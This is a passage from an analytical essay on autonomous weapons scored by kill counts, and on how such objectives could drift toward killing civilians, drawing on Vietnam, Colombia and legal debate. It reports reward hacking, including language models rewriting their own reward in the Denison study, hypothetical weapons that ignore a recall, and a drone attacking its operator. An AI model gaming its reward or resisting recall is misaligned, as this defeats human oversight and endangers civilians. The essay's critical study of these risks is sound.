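On any single day, a person who has stayed at home, fled or died counts the same, because none of them crosses the road. Over the month, killing scores highest because it prevents any later attempt to cross.

This score does not depend on who the people are. A weapon that correctly identified all ten as farmers would still earn 300 points for killing them. Better identification is one of the main advantages that defenders of autonomous weapons expect, but it would not protect these farmers unless the engineers also wrote the difference between farmers and fighters into the objective or into a limit on the weapon's actions.

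Engineers could deduct points for each death, and in this example a deduction of more than 3 points would put warnings ahead. But if people were hungry and warnings turned them back only half the time, warnings would score 150 and the deduction would have to exceed 15. A penalty that worked in the first month of a siege might fail in the sixth, when more people had to cross. The weapon's equipment also matters, because a drone that carries only explosives cannot put up a fence.

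*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical objective based on sound. A weapon has to reduce the enemy's presence by minimizing the gunfire it detects, and it begins to attack construction sites and firework celebrations. This would happen only if its sensors mistook such noises for gunfire and its attacks made less noise than they prevented. A weapon scored over a month would therefore attack a construction site, but one scored over a few minutes might not.

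A legal limit could rule out both hypothetical weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profiles represent people. It would also restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A weapon that counted tanks could still waste attacks on wrecks or decoys, but attacking farmers would be much less likely to raise its count.

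These proposals are not law. In November 2026, countries including the United States and Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The experts will instead draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding.

### Five predictions and how they could fail

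Engineers could test each of the following predictions without firing at anyone, using simulations or recordings in which they know who is a fighter.

**A weapon's labels will shift toward whatever raises its score.** This can happen only if the optimization can change the threshold or the training labels. People have shifted labels this way without lying. Abraham's sources said that Israeli officers sometimes defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and that the program then marked police officers and civil defence workers. The officers were responding to their superiors' demands, and a reward could have the same effect on a machine.

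Classifiers also get worse for reasons unrelated to a kill score. Colijn and Podar point out that the armies in a war may change their uniforms, and *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) notes that targeting models can misidentify civilian vehicles in unfamiliar terrain. But these problems may also make a classifier miss more fighters, while drift caused by a kill score should mostly make it label civilians as enemies. Engineers could test this by running the classifier on the same recordings before and after optimization. If it labelled no more civilians as enemies afterward, the prediction would be wrong for that weapon.

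**Easy targets will crowd out important ones.** South Vietnam's coastal patrols moved to crowded fishing grounds because they could search more boats there. Limited time was enough to cause this, without any dishonesty. Suppose a drone can fly for ten hours and needs five hours to find a hidden radar or half an hour to find a sentry. If each target earns one point, the drone can score 2 by hunting radars or 20 by hunting sentries, so a radar would have to earn more than ten points to be worth the search. Engineers could test this prediction by making the important targets gradually harder to find. The prediction would fail if the drone kept attacking them as often as a trained crew would, even when sentries earned more points per hour.

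**Harms that the score leaves out will grow.** The American planners who bombed hamlets in Vietnam did not want to strengthen the insurgency, so this mechanism does not need bad motives either. Engineers could count strikes on civilian sites per simulation, as Drinkall did, and track that count throughout training without including it in the reward. They should also divide it by the total number of strikes, since a weapon that strikes more often may hit more civilian sites even if they make up no larger a share of its targets.

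If both figures stayed flat or fell while the score rose, the weapon would be a counterexample. This could happen if a weapon that pursued tanks learned to avoid towns simply because they contained few tanks.

**Independent checks will diverge from the count.** If troops in the example district recovered one weapon from each dead fighter and none from dead civilians, the ratio of kills to weapons would be about 2.1 at the strict threshold and 4.9 at the loose one. The ratio was nearly 15 during Operation Speedy Express, probably in part because of invented bodies. Software would have no career reason to invent bodies. But American aircrews overcounted trucks in Laos largely because of a bad definition, and software would apply a bad definition at least as consistently as they did.

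The human record predicts that as an autonomous weapon's kill count rises, the share of fighters among the dead will fall. Investigators could test this by identifying a random sample of the dead, and the prediction would fail if the share stayed the same. Engineers would have to keep this check out of the weapon's reward. Colombian soldiers planted weapons on their victims to make them look like fighters, and an algorithm might also find a way to satisfy a check that earned points.

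**Accurate counting will not repair a wrong objective.** Dharna and colleagues distinguish a flawed reward from a learning environment with a gap that the system can exploit. Designers generally have to change the reward to fix the first problem and close the gap to fix the second, though the two problems overlap. Perfect identification would stop the district weapon from counting civilians, but it would not establish that killing the 50 fighters brought the war closer to an end. Attrition in Vietnam could have failed even with an exact body count and honest officers. To refute the prediction, engineers would have to improve only the weapon's sensors and find that the results commanders wanted, such as safer villages, improved along with the score.

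### Machines without careers or vengeance

Colijn and Podar conclude that people cannot reliably control autonomous weapons. In one of their scenarios, a weapon that keeps learning during a war attacks bridges and power plants to weaken the enemy's support. In another, a weapon ordered to defend a position ignores a recall. These invented scenarios illustrate possible failures but cannot show how often they would occur.

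Colijn and Podar also want regulators to focus on the classification algorithm rather than on the weapon's results. That would help with the weapon that counts its own kills, but not with the one that keeps a road empty.

Experiments give limited support to their concern about gaming. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two studies of reward hacking and rated the evidence as a consistent but weak positive signal. In one study, Denison and colleagues trained language models on tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward without having been trained to. They did so in less than 1 per cent of cases, and the training was artificial, but further training against gaming did not eliminate the behaviour.

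The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who has made the best-known case on the other side, argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It feels no fear or anger, and it could report violations by anyone on the battlefield. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey in which 17 per cent of soldiers and marines in Iraq agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents, and fewer than half said they would report a team member for unethical behaviour.

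Arkin lists pressure "to produce a high body count of the enemy" among the possible causes of war crimes. The pressure came from headquarters, which can put the same demand into a machine's reward, even though a machine is not moved by the prospect of promotion, as an ambitious colonel might be. The weapon in the district could hold its fire when unsure, but it would then score 92.5 instead of 239.

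Arkin wants designers to keep an autonomous weapon's behaviour within strict legal and ethical limits, and he does not propose training one to maximize kills. He lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remain. His later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, supports a moratorium until such weapons meet international standards. His argument is therefore compatible with the warning about kill objectives, but it depends on the limits staying in place when commanders want more kills.

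The Israeli officer who described the lower threshold made an argument much like Arkin's. He trusted a statistical program more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and said that "the machine did it coldly". If his disputed account is accurate, his superiors' demand for targets still endangered the people the program marked, even though the program could not act out of grief.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller extends the defence to unlawful orders in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that engineers may be able to program a weapon never to attack anyone it has identified as a civilian, whatever its commander orders. He also cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, so better sensors could save many lives.

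However, a rule that relies on the weapon's own labels gives no protection when they are wrong. The weapon in the district would obey Heller's rule at both thresholds, even as the number of civilians it killed rose from 47.5 to 190. For the rule to work under a kill objective, the people responsible for the labels would have to be independent of anyone or anything that gains from a higher score.

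Machines can also keep better records than soldiers. Heller expects that an order to commit a war crime would leave a trace in the weapon's system. A log could show who lowered a threshold and when, which would have helped investigators in Vietnam. But a log of only the weapon's labels would show 239 enemies killed and no civilians, so investigators would also need the original sensor data.

Such records will exist only if someone requires them. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected that the UN experts had deleted a requirement for effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to the ICRC, their draft again included a requirement of this kind by August.

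Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, puts more trust in testing. He argues that if the US Air Force really had simulated a drone that attacked its operator, the test would have succeeded by revealing the fault. He also warns that developers would learn to hide failures if every failed test caused a public outcry. That would be a Goodhart effect, since fewer reported failures would no longer mean a safer weapon. But a test can reveal gaming only if it measures something besides the score. Osei's two cleaning robots finished with the same sensor score, although only one had put any dirt in the bin.

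The comparison with soldiers is weakest for deliberate deception. The Colombian soldiers knew that their victims were not guerrillas and staged the bodies to conceal it. A weapon that counts its own kills has nobody to deceive, but if human analysts scored its kills from video, training could favour attacks from angles or distances at which civilians look like fighters. This would have a similar effect to staging a body, but without any intent to deceive.

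### Refusals and fleets

Soldiers sometimes refuse orders to fire. The artillery observer in the Mekong Delta who balked at firing into a populated village could not prevent the attack, but he forced his commander to lie in front of a witness. A weapon without a rule against the attack would have fired. Arkin acknowledges that armed forces may be reluctant to let robots refuse any order.

Heller replies that soldiers seem far more likely to carry out unlawful orders than to disobey them. The Colombian killings support him, since thousands of people died even though every soldier could have refused. Still, a few refusals can matter a lot if they produce witnesses or delay an attack, and an army that replaced its soldiers with machines would need another way to get the information those witnesses provide.

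A fleet of identical weapons could also repeat the same error everywhere. Suppose each of 100 crews independently has a 5 per cent chance of adopting a bad practice. On average five crews will adopt it, and there is almost no chance that all 100 will. If one software update for 100 weapons has a 5 per cent chance of introducing the same practice, the average is still five weapons, but either all 100 will have it or none will.

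Using the same software in every weapon would also make the error harder to notice. In the 9th Infantry Division, one battalion captured far more weapons than the others, which cast doubt on the other battalions' reports. If ten autonomous weapons ran the same software in similar districts, their ratios of kills to captured weapons might all be equally bad, and an analyst comparing them would see nothing unusual. An army could guard against this by running different versions side by side, but it would need a better measure than the kill count to choose between them.

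On the other hand, once engineers knew about the fault, they could correct a whole fleet with one update, without the dismissals and prosecutions that followed the Colombian killings. Machines would have an advantage if an independent check found errors quickly. Without such a check, a fleet could do more harm than any single battalion before anyone noticed.

### What the people who set the objective can foresee

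Nobody who sets a weapon's objective can foresee every way the weapon might game it, but the human record makes the general failure foreseeable. An officer who plans to score a weapon by its own count of enemies needs only its two error rates and a rough idea of the population to work out that looser labels will raise the score. Heller argues that an operator could hardly plead ignorance if he kept using a weapon he knew had acted unpredictably, especially if it had violated the law. What soldiers did in Vietnam or Colombia gives weaker warning than an earlier failure by the same weapon, and probably would not by itself prove the intent or knowledge that most war crimes require. But it gives the people who choose the objective a strong reason to find out, before they use the weapon, how many civilians it counts as enemies.
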